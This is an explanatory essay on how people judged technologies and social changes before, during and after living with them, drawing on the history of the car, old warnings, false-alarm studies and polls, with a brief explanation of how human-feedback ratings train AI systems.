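# How past generations judged the futures they did not choose

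## What is being asked, and whose judgement counts?

People have repeatedly ended up living in worlds their ancestors would have rejected, and sometimes in worlds they once opposed themselves. Twentieth-century Americans saw cars take over the streets, women move into paid work and divorce become widely accepted, and each change had opponents who expected to regret it. Historians have collected what such people wrote, pollsters have questioned their descendants, and philosophers argue over whose judgement to trust. The question has recently become practical because companies train artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly on people's immediate approval of the systems' output, which may be a poor guide to what the same people would think after living with the results.

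In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines bringing a clever person from the eighteenth century, such as Benjamin Franklin, to the early twenty-first. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved. Yudkowsky thinks he would also be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened", and that anyone who doubts this overrates how normal their own time is. A modern reader can think of reasons why Franklin should find the present acceptable, but those reasons might not persuade him.

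Yudkowsky expects any good future to unsettle present-day people in the same way, but he says that shock is no evidence that an idea is right, since most possible changes make things worse. He also tested this on himself by inventing a fictional society out of arguably good ideas that offended him. Its members hid their science textbooks and thought it rude to discuss science in public, much as people avoid giving away the end of a film. After a while he began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be sensible, though nobody had tried the idea in the meantime. It is hard to tell from outside whether he had seen something true or had merely got used to the idea, and the same doubt applies when the views of a whole generation change.

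In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, the writer Holden Karnofsky likewise supposes that a description of today's world could have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, or even fifty. He considers today's world "probably much better on the whole", but he judges it as someone who lives in it. Franklin could compare two worlds but would have spent only a few days in the modern one, while a present-day American knows the modern world thoroughly but has no other to compare it with. When they disagree, whose judgement should count, and for what?

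### Three judges of the motor car

Three groups of people judge any large change: those who form a view before its consequences arrive, those who live through the transition, and those born afterwards. Someone who lives long enough can belong to two of these groups. Americans in all three have judged the motor car.

Many Americans wanted a car before cars had changed daily life. James Flink (1975), in *The Car Culture*, argues that demand exceeded supply even though buyers had to pay cash for unreliable machines without a warranty. An early investor in Ford described the demand in 1903 as "a perfect craze". Flink grants that farmers were hostile, but holds that their hostility was local, aimed at reckless driving, and mainly limited to 1904 to 1906.

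Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, dispute this. Country people called the car the "devil wagon". Cars frightened horses and killed livestock, and many farm women stopped driving their buggies for fear of meeting one. Farmers in Minnesota shot a chauffeur in the back. Others, near Sacramento, dug ditches across several roads in 1909 and caught thirteen cars. Kline and Pinch found resistance in several states over nearly a decade, but no national leadership behind it. Their argument about the dates is stronger than Flink's, since the Sacramento ditches fall well outside the period he gives. Neither side can say what share of farmers felt this way.

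The people who lived through the transition to cars also disagreed with one another. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) estimates that well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents between 1920 and 1929. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Most city people had regarded the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others, and children played there. In 1923 some 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring cars to have a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The car trade paid for a large campaign against the measure, and voters rejected it by seven to one.

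Elsewhere, people were already strongly attached to the car. In *The Big Change*, Frederick Lewis Allen (1952) recalls two women on small incomes in Muncie, Indiana, who spoke to sociologists in the 1920s. One, a mother of nine, said she would rather go without clothes than give up the car, and the other said she would give up food first. According to Norton, most Americans had accepted by 1930, "readily or grudgingly", that streets were chiefly for motor traffic.

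Surveys record the judgements of people born afterwards. For its *1999 Millennium Survey*, the Pew Research Center interviewed 1,546 Americans in April and May, nearly all of them too young to remember a time before the Model T. According to *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters*, Pew's account of the results, 91% called the automobile a change for the better. Only 52% said the same of the growth of the suburbs, which Allen had put first in his list of the car's social effects. Evidently people can approve of an invention almost unanimously while being lukewarm about its effects.

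People can endorse the car without wanting to depend on it. ASU News' *ASU study finds Americans' attitudes toward car-free living are changing* (2026) describes a survey in which Arizona State University researchers asked American car owners whether they would ever consider living without a car. 18% said yes and another 40% said "maybe one day". Saying yes did not commit anyone to giving up a car, and the researchers think that living without one is not practical for most owners today. Still, people who had once lived without a car were more likely to be interested. They may have learned something from the experience, or those who chose to live that way may already have been inclined to like it.

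Some evidence also suggests that people raised among cars judge them by a special standard. *Motonormativity* (Walker, Tapp and Davis, 2023) gave 2,157 British adults statements that differed only in a few words. Three quarters agreed that people shouldn't smoke in crowded places where others have to breathe the fumes, but 17% agreed when the statement was about driving. Walker and colleagues call this an unconscious bias. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since driving gets people to work and smoking does not, but the gap is large, at 58 points. A later study of 2,035 people in several countries, *Why do cars get a free ride?* (Walker and te Brömmelstroet, 2025), linked such judgements to people's social surroundings, their nationality and whether they lived in the countryside. These links are correlations, but we would expect them if growing up with something shapes the standard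 people apply to it.

### Beliefs, values and the terms for each

*Approval at the time* is a favourable judgement people make before they have lived with the consequences of a change, as in the craze of 1903. *Later endorsement* is a favourable judgement people make after they have lived with the consequences. The women in Muncie and Pew's respondents both gave later endorsement, though the mother of nine could presumably remember life without cars and hardly anyone in Pew's sample could.

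Earlier and later generations can judge the same future differently without having different values. *Value change* means a shift in what people care about, not in what they believe will happen. One way to separate the two is to imagine giving the earlier judges a full and accurate account of what followed. Any disagreement this would resolve is about facts, and the rest is about values.

In 1906 Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, said that nothing had spread "socialistic feeling" in America more than the automobile, which offered a picture of "the arrogance of wealth". This may have been a fair description of 1906, but it failed as a guide to where the car was leading because it rested on the mistaken belief that cars would remain a luxury. Allen sets the remark beside the women of Muncie to show how quickly cars stopped being one. Wilson could have changed his mind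 about the danger without changing his values if he had known what a car would cost in 1925.

In 1924 a Philadelphia magistrate complained to drivers in his courtroom that children would soon have no rights in the streets. His forecast was close to correct. Most people today would accept it but not see why he complained, because they think a busy road is no place for a child to play. The magistrate thought the driver should give way. More information about traffic would not have settled the quarrel over city streets, because both sides knew that cars killed children but disagreed about whether the child or the driver was in the wrong place.

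Sometimes the thing being judged changes while people are judging it. The car that farmers fought in 1905 was a rich visitor's toy that tended to get stuck in the mud. The Model T, which Ford introduced in late 1908, was cheap and sat high enough to clear a rutted road. Kline and Pinch report from the census that 30% of farm households owned a car by 1920, compared with 24% of other households. Some of the farmers who had fought the early cars had surely changed their minds by then, but they were judging a different machine.

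### How ratings train an AI system

Approval at the time matters for AI because of *learning from human feedback*, a method that trains a system to produce outputs that people, or a model of people, rate highly. Its standard form has four steps.

1. The developer starts with a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes fluently but has no settled tendency to be useful.
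2. The model produces two answers to the same request. A person reads both and marks the better one, usually within minutes.
3. From many thousands of these choices the developer trains a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made.
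4. The language model then answers a large number of new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty normally keeps it from drifting too far from where it began.

Suppose someone asks a model whether to leave a steady job. The rater can see whether the advice is clear, kind and plausible, but not how the person fares a year later, and none of the four steps gives the model that information. Replacing the human rater with an AI that imitates human choices makes the process cheaper, but the rating still comes before the outcome. Developers also use signals that don't depend on anyone's approval, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. No such test exists for advice, explanation or argument, and it would take experiments to find out how reliable ratings are there.

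A single answer from an AI system matters much less than the motor car did, but training applies the raters' preferences to every later conversation the system has. The raters are in roughly the same position as the car buyers of 1903, who could say whether they liked the car in front of them.

### What each kind of source can show

Most of what survives from before the 1930s is commentary, which can establish that a view existed and how its holders defended it, but not how many people held it. The people who left it were articulate and often interested parties. Flink's evidence that "fanatical opposition" to cars was rare includes a 1903 remark in *Horseless Age*, a motor trade journal. Manufacturers courted reporters with free drives, and motoring clubs ran what they called a campaign of education among newspapermen. The surviving commentary from opponents is no more representative. Norton's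 *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes letters to the *St. Louis Star* urging pedestrians to organise, including one that proposed an "antiautomobile league", but people who write such letters are the angry ones.

What people did is a useful check, but it has to be interpreted carefully. The Cincinnati petition on its own suggests that the city was ready to curb the car, while the vote suggests that hardly anybody was. Purchases are ambiguous too. Car registrations in the United States rose from under 2.5 million in 1915 to over 26 million in 1930, by Allen's figures. A family that bought a car in 1928 showed that it preferred owning a car to going without one in a town where shops, employers and neighbours had already arranged themselves around cars, but not whether it would have chosen that arrangement.

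Regular national polling on samples meant to represent the whole public began only in the mid-1930s, with George Gallup and his competitors, after the argument over the streets was largely finished, so no poll of Americans exists from before the car. Earlier counts covered only narrow groups. There is good evidence about Muncie's high-school pupils, whom the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd asked in the 1920s what they quarrelled about with their parents. In an extract from the Lynds' book *Middletown* in Macmillan's *American Voices*, use of the car came fifth among twelve possible causes for the 348 boys and fourth for the 382 girls.

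Unlike the other sources, predictions can be checked by later generations, provided the forecaster was specific. In late 1900 Albert Pope, then the country's leading maker of bicycles and cars, predicted that within ten years the large cities would have more automobiles in use than they then had horses. He gave a place, a quantity and a date, so counts of the horses in 1900 and the automobiles in 1910 would settle it. Few of his contemporaries were as specific. A Patent Office examiner observed in 1901 that confidence in the automobile's future was "as common as it is usually vague". Even a fairly definite fear can be hard to check if nobody kept good figures. Early critics worried that the car would empty the country churches, and historians still disagree over whether attendance fell or rose.

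## Were the predictions about new technologies right?

Albert Pope's forecast about automobiles and city horses was right about the direction of change but wrong about the timing, which he put several years too early. The 1900 census counted nearly three million horses kept off farms, mostly in towns, and by 1910 the country had fewer than half a million registered motor vehicles.

Warnings are harder to score than Pope's forecast, because we need to know more than whether the harm happened. If the harm never comes, and would not have come even without precautions, the warning was a *false alarm*. A warning that people heeded can look like a false alarm afterwards, because the precautions prevented the harm that would have shown it was right. In other cases the harm comes and people go on regretting it, or it comes much as the critics said but later generations don't mind.

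### Six technologies and their critics

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story in which a god offers writing to an Egyptian king. The king replies that it will "create forgetfulness in the learners' souls, because they will not use their memories", and that readers will seem to know a great deal while knowing little. He was probably right about memory. Plato's contemporary Xenophon describes a dinner guest who knew the whole *Iliad* and *Odyssey* by heart. Very few people would attempt that now, and hardly anyone minds. The king's second prediction is too vague to check. The story is also a slightly odd example of panic over a new invention, since the Greeks had been using an alphabet for more than three centuries.

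Coffee houses opened in England around 1650. In December 1675 Charles II ordered them to close, complaining that idle people met there and spread "False, Malitious and Scandalous Reports" about his government. The outcry was so great that he withdrew the order in under two weeks. His fear had some basis, because people did agitate in coffee houses. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside the Café de Foy, two days before a crowd took the Bastille, though he might have done the same outside a wine shop. Most people today would count free political talk among the best things about coffee houses. The *Women's Petition Against Coffee*, a pamphlet of 1674, complained that the drink made husbands impotent, which was false and may not have been meant seriously.

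The wool workers who petitioned against machinery in Leeds in 1786 were much more exact. They counted 170 scribbling machines, which prepared raw wool for spinning, in the country south-west of the town. They estimated that each did the work of ten men in a twelve-hour shift, and that the machines around Leeds had left about 4,000 men without a living. Weavers later lost their livelihoods too. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s and only a few thousand by the early 1860s. Machines did not leave most of the country permanently idle, but the petitioners were writing about their own trade. Few people regret the machines now, partly because the workers who lost by them died long ago and people alive today have known only the benefit of cheap cloth.

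The telephone attracted hopes as well as fears. William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, saw little value in it and in late 1876 declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's patents for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* calls this perhaps the most famous blunder in American business. In 1878 Bell correctly predicted to investors that a central office would connect homes and shops across a city and that wires would later join one city to another. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reviewed the early forecasts in a book. In *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, Prusak (2013) recalls that book as a lesson in expecting too much of machines. Journalists and reformers had predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but the police and the people building the network had not.

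In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic fraternal society, asked its members to discuss whether the telephone broke up home life and the old practice of visiting friends. The sociologist Claude Fischer later studied how Americans used the telephone up to 1940 and found that they mostly used it to keep up ties they already had, so the worry that it was harming friendships seems unfounded.

The motor car prompted many kinds of warnings. Woodrow Wilson feared that it would spread socialism, which it did not. Children did lose the streets, as the Philadelphia magistrate said they would, but few people now think children had a right to them. More than 30,000 Americans still die on the roads each year. Everyone regrets these deaths, but the great majority think well of the car, so a warning can be correct about a harm without showing that the invention was a mistake.

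In 1950 Daniel Marsh, the president of Boston University, said that if the television craze continued with the programmes then on offer, "we are destined to have a nation of morons". Economists have since tested a similar claim, using the fact that television reached American cities at different times in the 1940s and 1950s. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2008) compared pupils who had grown up with television before school age with similar pupils who had not. The early viewers did no worse in tests taken in 1965, and perhaps very slightly better. This result is hard to reconcile with Marsh's prediction, though it doesn't show what a lifetime of viewing did to adults' reading habits.

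### Did the critics lose the argument or only the audience?

In October 2025 a blogger writing as algon33 reviewed past fears about television, coffee shops, textile machines and books, and concluded that "the doomers were right." Books devalued memorisation, machines put textile workers out of work, and coffee shops produced revolutionaries. The post was addressing the argument that people have always feared new things and the world has always been fine. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had compared fears of AI catastrophe to old fears about coffee.

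In this account, warnings about morals also came true. People who opposed easier divorce said there would be more of it, and there was. Others thought that Dungeons & Dragons would make devils seem like acceptable company, and readers are now hardly bothered by a devil as the hero of a story. Algon33 thinks most of these changes were worth having, but adds that this judgement reflects present-day values. People in the ancient world might think our lives poorer because we don't recite poetry or sing together for entertainment, or let children roam alone.

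Some old warnings that are now counted as mistakes were accurate forecasts. If a critic said that X would happen and that X was bad, and X happened, then the forecast was right, even if people now like X. Those people disagree with the critic's values. The wool workers, the king in the *Phaedrus* and the Philadelphia magistrate were all better forecasters than their reputations suggest.

But the argument works for every example only if some of the predictions are read generously. A warning that coffee shops would destroy society is so vague that almost any later upheaval could confirm it. Algon33 concedes this in part, saying that people tended to predict that society would collapse when they might have predicted that coffee shops would produce rebels. The claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works comes without evidence, and Gentzkow and Shapiro's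 results count against the part about television, at least for schoolchildren.

Critics can also correctly predict a change but mistake its cause. Divorce in the United States had been rising for about a century before California passed the first no-fault divorce law in 1969. The law may have sped up the rise, but it also resulted from attitudes that had already changed, so blocking it would not have kept divorce as rare as it was in 1900.

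People do not always get used to new technologies, either. In June 1945 a group of atomic bomb project scientists led by the physicist James Franck warned the American government that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. Some strategists believe the weapons have prevented a third world war, but people who have lived with them all their lives still mostly wish they did not have to. Social media may be another example. Plenty of people who grew up with it say they dislike it and stay because their friends are there. If so, they are in a situation that few of them would have chosen and that none of them can get out of alone. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so it is a less certain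 example than the bomb.

The warnings in algon33's list also differ from the fears about AI that prompted it, because nearly all the old examples concern a way of life. A society can stop reciting epic poems and carry on happily, but it can't recover from extinction. The history of changing manners is therefore weak evidence about whether a warning of extinction is correct.

### Is alarm usually mistaken?

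American Heritage remarks that few things are more amusing than our ancestors' failure to foresee the future. Collections of old panics are poor evidence because they select for that amusement. Forty warnings that now look silly might come from fifty warnings in all or from five hundred, and the collection would be the same. To know how often alarm is mistaken, we would also need the warnings that nobody finds funny.

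Collections of silly predictions understate how often past warnings were right. They leave out warnings that still seem sensible, such as those doctors gave about asbestos, and they can count a correct forecast as silly if people no longer mind the result. Warnings that people acted on are also easily mistaken for false alarms. In the 1970s, American scientists worried that nitrites, which keep cured meat free of botulism, could form carcinogens in the body. Regulators decided against a ban, but in 1978 they required bacon producers to use less nitrite and add a compound such as vitamin C to block the reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, published by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, includes the nitrite scare, although the precaution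 had changed what people were eating.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a report by the European Environment Agency, checked cases like these one by one. They searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and ended up with 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. For each they looked first for a verdict from an international scientific body, then from a national one, and then went to the journals. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had acted against the supposed risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" that it wasn't there. They took that phrase from climate science, where it meant a probability of 67 to 95%. Adding up the cases in their list gives these totals:

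| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Four out of 88 is a small number, given that most cases came from writers looking for false alarms. The other three were a feared return of a maize disease in 1971, the long American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and swine flu. In 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never arrived, but officials found a raised rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a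 rare nerve disease, among people who had been vaccinated. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. So precautions can kill people too, although Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time.

The figure of four depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. The MMR scare, in which a study of 12 children led many British parents to refuse a vaccine, was a false alarm in both the ordinary sense and the one used here. Hansen and Tickner leave it out because no government restricted the vaccine. They also leave out the 32 cases where the science was unsettled. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, so at least one of those cases now looks much more like a false alarm. If all the unsettled cases and unregulated alarms had turned out harmless, the total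 would be 47, or just over half. The true total must be lower, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

The count of real risks is also open to question. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), a reply to an earlier version of the review, objects that the review labels many uncertain risks as real. Regulators often assume the worst about a chemical as a precaution, and Cox complains that the review treated such assumptions as measurements and some statistical associations as proven causes. The list does look uneven, since it includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe, as a real risk alongside asbestos in schools. Cox's criticism weakens the claim that 28 of the alarms were right, but it doesn't show that they were false, since an uncertain risk may still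 be real.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored, but this doesn't follow from their numbers. They counted alleged false alarms, while the ignored warnings come from case studies that the Agency had picked because the warnings were ignored. A collection of amusing panics has the same selection bias in the opposite direction.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample because he could not pick cases to suit a conclusion. He used 31 health alarms from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had already listed as public controversies in a 1977 book. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of Mazur's book of the same name, reports that 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. That is 58%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Warnings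 from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agents or campaign groups. Warnings that the press or the sources pushed hard were no more or less likely to be right than others.

Mazur's list includes only warnings about health that became controversial. Nobody has compiled a similar list for warnings about morals or family life, where people would find it much harder to agree on what counts as harm. Still, in the best sample available, someone who dismissed every warning would have been wrong slightly more often than right.

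### Leaded petrol and the cost of reassurance

Claims that a technology is safe are also predictions. In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang in the air over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered this. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, General Motors' chemist Thomas Midgley replied that the company had given the matter "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data, and was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

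General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals, under terms that let its maker, the Ethyl Corporation, comment on and approve drafts. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and another 35 showed severe symptoms. The Bureau published its findings the day after the fifth death. On 1 November the *New York Times* ran the headline "No peril to public after long experiments with motor exhausts". Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, called the study inadequate because it had used too few animals for too short a time.

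Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had refused to do research on General Motors' terms, made a much better forecast in 1925. He said lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. About 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005). Blood surveys in the United States began in 1976, and *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that the lead in people's blood then fell closely in line with the use of leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, used up its remaining stocks in 2021 (ZME Science, 2022).

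McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high exposure to lead as young children. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, a figure that Duke University's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) repeats. That is an average of about two and a half points each for some 320 million people. These estimates come from models, because nobody tested most of these children, but there is no serious doubt that lead lowered IQ.

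Leaded petrol differs from the other technologies because most of the people it harmed couldn't tell. Aaron Reuben, one of the researchers, compares the effect on most people's mental health to "a low-grade fever", which wouldn't send anyone to hospital. Drivers used leaded petrol for half a century, and most had no complaint. An investigator could learn from their later endorsement that the car ran well, but would need blood tests and epidemiology to find the damage.

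### How the optimists did

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000*. It listed a hundred inventions and advances that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion supporting each prediction, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

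In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each forecast on the list from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that hadn't happened yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or better. This was fairly strict, since a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 would fail. About 45% passed. Direct-to-home satellite broadcasts and pervasive business use of computers scored very well. Human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining scored badly.

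Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, examines how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Their sentence may mean merely that they thought most of the items likely. But they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 5/6, or 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the hundred innovations on the first list had a better than 83% chance in their view, and more than 80 should have arrived. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, but grants that some of the forecasts were too ambiguous to grade well and that no one had asked other experts of 1967 for comparison.

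Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in all other fields. In 1967 computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable, so forecasters who extended the trend did well, while those predicting hibernation had no such trend to extend.

Other professional optimists have done worse, at least when graded strictly. The software engineer Dan Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough and clear enough to check, leaving out predictions whose dates had not yet passed. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. A widely repeated figure for Kurzweil is 86%, but Luu got 7% from the same list of predictions that an article cited for the higher figure. The gap is so large that the score must depend a good deal on how much credit the grader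 gives to predictions that came true only partly or late.

Most of Mazur's warnings were about products already in use, where somebody had found a reason for concern, whereas Kahn and Wiener were guessing at inventions up to 33 years ahead. We therefore can't conclude from Mazur's 58% and Kahn and Wiener's 45% that pessimists predict better. Neither group was right often enough for anyone to trust it without looking at the particular case.

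The optimists' scores also leave out how an invention affected people's lives, which matters most to those who will live with it. A forecaster who said in 1967 that businesses would use computers everywhere gets full marks whether or not the computers improved anyone's working life. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) describes how the historian Jill Lepore looked back at forecasts from 1968. She found that most of the machines people expected now exist, but that their consequences were mostly "wildly different from those anticipated". Pool, who later studied the telephone forecasts, was one of the contributors Lepore thought more prescient. Another, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly expected pictures and text to travel over networks almost as widely as telephone calls, but wrote that he could not guess "what all this will do to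 the world".

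## What did people tell pollsters after living with the changes?

Forecasters like Pierce had to guess how people would judge a change, but pollsters can ask those who have lived through it. In March 1939 the Gallup Poll asked Americans whether they would rather have lived in "the horse-and-buggy days", and 70% said no while 25% said yes. When asked whether Americans had been "happier and more contented" then, 63% said yes and 27% said no. At least 33% of the sample must have thought people were happier in those days but not wanted to live in them. Many were speaking from memory, since anyone over 45 had been at least a teenager when Ford introduced the Model T.

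The blog post *Those were the days* (2011) breaks down the answers by economic status. Only 11% of the wealthy would rather have lived in the past, compared with 18% of people of average means, about a quarter of the poor, 37% of those on government work schemes and 53% of those on direct relief. Opinions about happiness differed much less, as 67% of the wealthy and 80% of those on relief thought people had been happier in the past. The wealthy and relief groups were small (36 and 59 people), but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points, and the larger groups in between follow the same pattern.

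The post suggests that people took "happier and more contented" to mean the non-material side of life. The two questions are also about different people, so someone could believe that Americans in general had been happier without thinking they would have been happy themselves. People also want things other than contentment. A parent whose diabetic child was alive because of insulin, which doctors first used in 1922, would hardly have swapped 1939 for a more contented age.

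Which period people preferred depended heavily on how they were doing in 1939. A man on relief was comparing the old days with the tenth year of a depression, and he may have pictured himself in the past with a job. The 70% who preferred the present did, in a sense, endorse the changes afterwards, but they were judging the car, the radio, the hospital and everything else together. Gallup's samples at the time also under-represented women, Black Americans and Southerners, so the national figures are only approximate.

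### Inventions and social changes

Sixty years later, Pew Research Center asked about changes one at a time. It put each item in its 1999 survey to about half of the respondents, which gives a margin of error of roughly four points. These are some of the answers, in per cent:

| Change | For the better | For the worse | Not much difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| The automobile | 91 | 6 | 3 |
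| The computer | 87 | 8 | 2 |
| The civil rights movement | 84 | 5 | 8 |
| Women in the workplace | 83 | 10 | 6 |
| Television | 73 | 21 | 4 |
| Birth control pills | 72 | 10 | 13 |
| Nuclear energy | 48 | 30 | 14 |
| Legalisation of abortion | 34 | 42 | 17 |
| More acceptance of divorce | 30 | 53 | 13 |
| Wide use of credit cards | 22 | 68 | 7 |
| Nuclear weapons | 19 | 63 | 11 |

Respondents mostly rated technologies higher than social changes, though they rated the civil rights movement above television and put nuclear weapons last. Part of the difference comes from which changes the pollsters chose. They asked about radio and the computer because these had succeeded, and they didn't ask about leaded petrol. They included divorce and abortion because Americans were still arguing about them.

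Inventions are also easier to ignore than changes in what other people consider acceptable. Someone who dislikes the radio can switch it off, but someone who believes that marriage is for life has to live among people who no longer agree, possibly including their spouse. This doesn't explain the car's high score, since pedestrians can't avoid traffic. That score may be high because hardly anyone in 1999 could remember streets without traffic.

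The wording also favored inventions. Pew asked about "the automobile" rather than its effects, whereas "more acceptance of divorce" describes a change in attitudes to something most people consider sad even when they think it necessary. A comparable question about cars, such as one about more acceptance of 40,000 road deaths a year, would surely have scored below the automobile's 91%.

People directly affected by a change often liked it more. Pew Research Center found that 87% of women and 78% of men approved of women in the workplace. Among women aged 30 to 49, 43% called the acceptance of divorce a change for the better, compared with 24% of men. Among suburban residents, 63% liked the growth of the suburbs, compared with 42% of people in rural areas.

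The simplest explanation is that these groups gained most. Women's paid work gave many of them an income of their own, and easier divorce gave some a way out of a bad marriage. But suburban residents' approval partly reflects who stayed, since most had chosen to live there and those who hated it could leave. The people who lost most may also be missing from surveys. When Pew asked in 1999 whether the automobile had been a change for the better, its sample could not include the roughly three million Americans who had been killed by cars.

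People close to a change sometimes like it less than others do. Only 66% of parents with children under 18 thought television was a change for the better, compared with 78% of other adults, presumably because parents were watching its effects on their children. Black and white Americans approved of the civil rights movement almost equally, at 85% and 84%. But when Pew Research Center asked people to name, in their own words, the country's greatest failure of the century, 21% of Black respondents and only 6% of white ones named the treatment of minorities. People who approve of a movement with a respected name may therefore still disagree a good deal about what it was for.

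### Do the answers last?

A decade later, the Pew Research Center asked about some of the newer inventions again. *Current Decade Rates as Worst in 50 Years* (2009) found that the share of Americans calling mobile phones a change for the worse had fallen from 22% to 14%, while the share calling them a change for the better had risen from 66% to 69%.

Approval of email, by contrast, fell slightly, from 71% to 65%, but fewer people were critical of it too. More people said it hadn't made much difference. Among adults under 30, the share who said this rose from 6% to a quarter, while approval fell from 82% to 69%. Only 1% of them thought email was a change for the worse.

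Perhaps email mattered less to these young people because by 2009 they had other ways of sending messages. They might also have been unable to say whether email had improved life because they had never known life without it. But that explanation may be weaker, since hardly anyone in 1999 could remember a time before radio, and 96% still approved of it. In either case, a fall in approval on this kind of question needn't mean that people regret the change.

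Americans turned against the atomic bomb. Gallup asked several times whether its development had been a good or bad thing, and *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion* (Moore, 1998) reports the results. Just after Japan surrendered in 1945, 69% said it was a good thing and 17% a bad thing. The share saying "good" was 55% in 1947 and 59% in 1949. It had fallen to 37% when Gallup asked again in 1990, and was 36% in 1998, when 61% said "bad". YouGov's *A-bomb legacy* (2015) reports a separate poll in which 20% thought the invention of nuclear weapons was a good thing and 62% a bad thing.

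The people Gallup questioned in 1945 were judging a weapon that seemed to have just ended a war. Their approval mostly reflected how the bomb looked at the time, before they had lived with a Soviet bomb or with missiles that could reach Chicago in half an hour. The series has a 41-year gap, so it cannot show when opinion changed, or whether the hydrogen bomb, the Cuban missile crisis or the arms race of the 1980s contributed most.

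Approval of dropping the bombs on Japan fell less far. Gallup (2005) reports 85% approval in August 1945, 53% in 1990 and 57% in 2005. In 1990, most Americans regretted the bomb's development and most also approved of its use. Someone could consistently hold both views by believing that the bomb saved lives in 1945 but has endangered many more since. In a 2025 Pew survey described by Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, only 35% thought the bombings were justified, 31% thought they were not, and a third were unsure. Very few respondents were undecided on Gallup's question, so the difference between 57% and 35% probably exaggerates how far opinion moved.

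Regretting the bomb also did not mean wanting to give it up. As support for the bomb's development fell in the late 1940s, support for making more bombs rose. *Time* magazine reported that 70% of Americans wanted to continue production, up from 61% in May 1946. *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World* (Kafura, 2020) reported that two thirds of Americans in 2020 said no country should be allowed to have nuclear weapons. People can consistently want a world without the bomb and still want their own country to keep its bombs for as long as other countries have theirs.

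### Using something and wishing it did not exist

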